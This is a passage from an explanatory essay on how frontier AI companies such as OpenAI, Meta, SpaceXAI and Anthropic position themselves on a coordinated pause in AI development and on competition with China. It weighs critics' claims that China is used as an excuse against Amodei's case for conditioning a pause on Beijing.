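OpenAI's record is mixed. It asked for strict chip controls on China in 2025, then stayed in a trade association that opposed them. Its leaders now support federal safety rules, and in December they argued that labs should prove their safeguards before building more advanced systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI has never campaigned for the US lead the way Anthropic has, so it would probably fight a cap at home harder than parity with China.

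Meta has opposed a coordinated slowdown and funded candidates who favour light regulation, but has taken no known position on sales to China. That makes it the lab most likely to treat a cap as the greater threat. SpaceXAI is harder to judge because Musk supported SB 1047 and Amodei's essay, yet his company has bought chips as fast as almost anyone and has sued over a much smaller rule than a cap.

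Anthropic has told policymakers that Chinese leadership in AI would be "among the greatest threats" to a safe transition to powerful AI. It left a trade association over the chip bills and has done nothing comparable to resist rules at home. It would probably fight parity harder than a freeze that also bound China. It would also have strong reasons to fight a freeze that bound only the US, because such a freeze could lead to parity within a few years without tight export controls, and because it has $895 billion in commitments to meet.

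### Is China just an excuse?

Critics think companies mention China mainly to avoid limits at home, since a company that makes a pause conditional on Beijing can support one without expecting it to happen. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not believe Anthropic's June call was genuine, and that Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

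Anthropic's finances add to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its share sale, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, only days before the June proposal. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. A speed limit could help the leader stay ahead. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delays, so investors did not seem worried. Shares move for many reasons, but the rise is consistent with the view that the delays cost Anthropic little.

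This reading fits some of the industry. In 2025, OpenAI used competition with China to ask for protection from state safety laws. Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that would help China take the lead in AI. Most of the rules these groups resisted would barely have slowed American labs. OpenAI and Brockman's allies at Andreessen Horowitz have been much less active on chip sales, which affect China's position more directly.

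The argument that China is only an excuse fits Anthropic less well. Amodei wants federal testing with the power to block models, and states free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying those rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. None of these positions depends on China. A company using China only as an excuse would have little reason to volunteer for so much regulation at home, even if it expected its competitors to suffer more.

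Amodei's condition is also reasonable given his other beliefs. If the US lead is 6 to 12 months and China taking the lead would be a disaster, then the United States can't safely pause alone for long. People who want far stricter limits than Anthropic does partly agree. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the US lead would last, and so will probably require a deal with China.

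Lifland disagrees with Amodei about who should move first. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if China refused. Amodei expects that China would use an American pause to catch up. They disagree about how Chinese leaders would respond, and nobody has evidence from a real pause. A short pause would take a few months off a lead that Amodei already wants to use partly for safety, but a company with commitments of $895 billion has an obvious interest in not being the one to try it.
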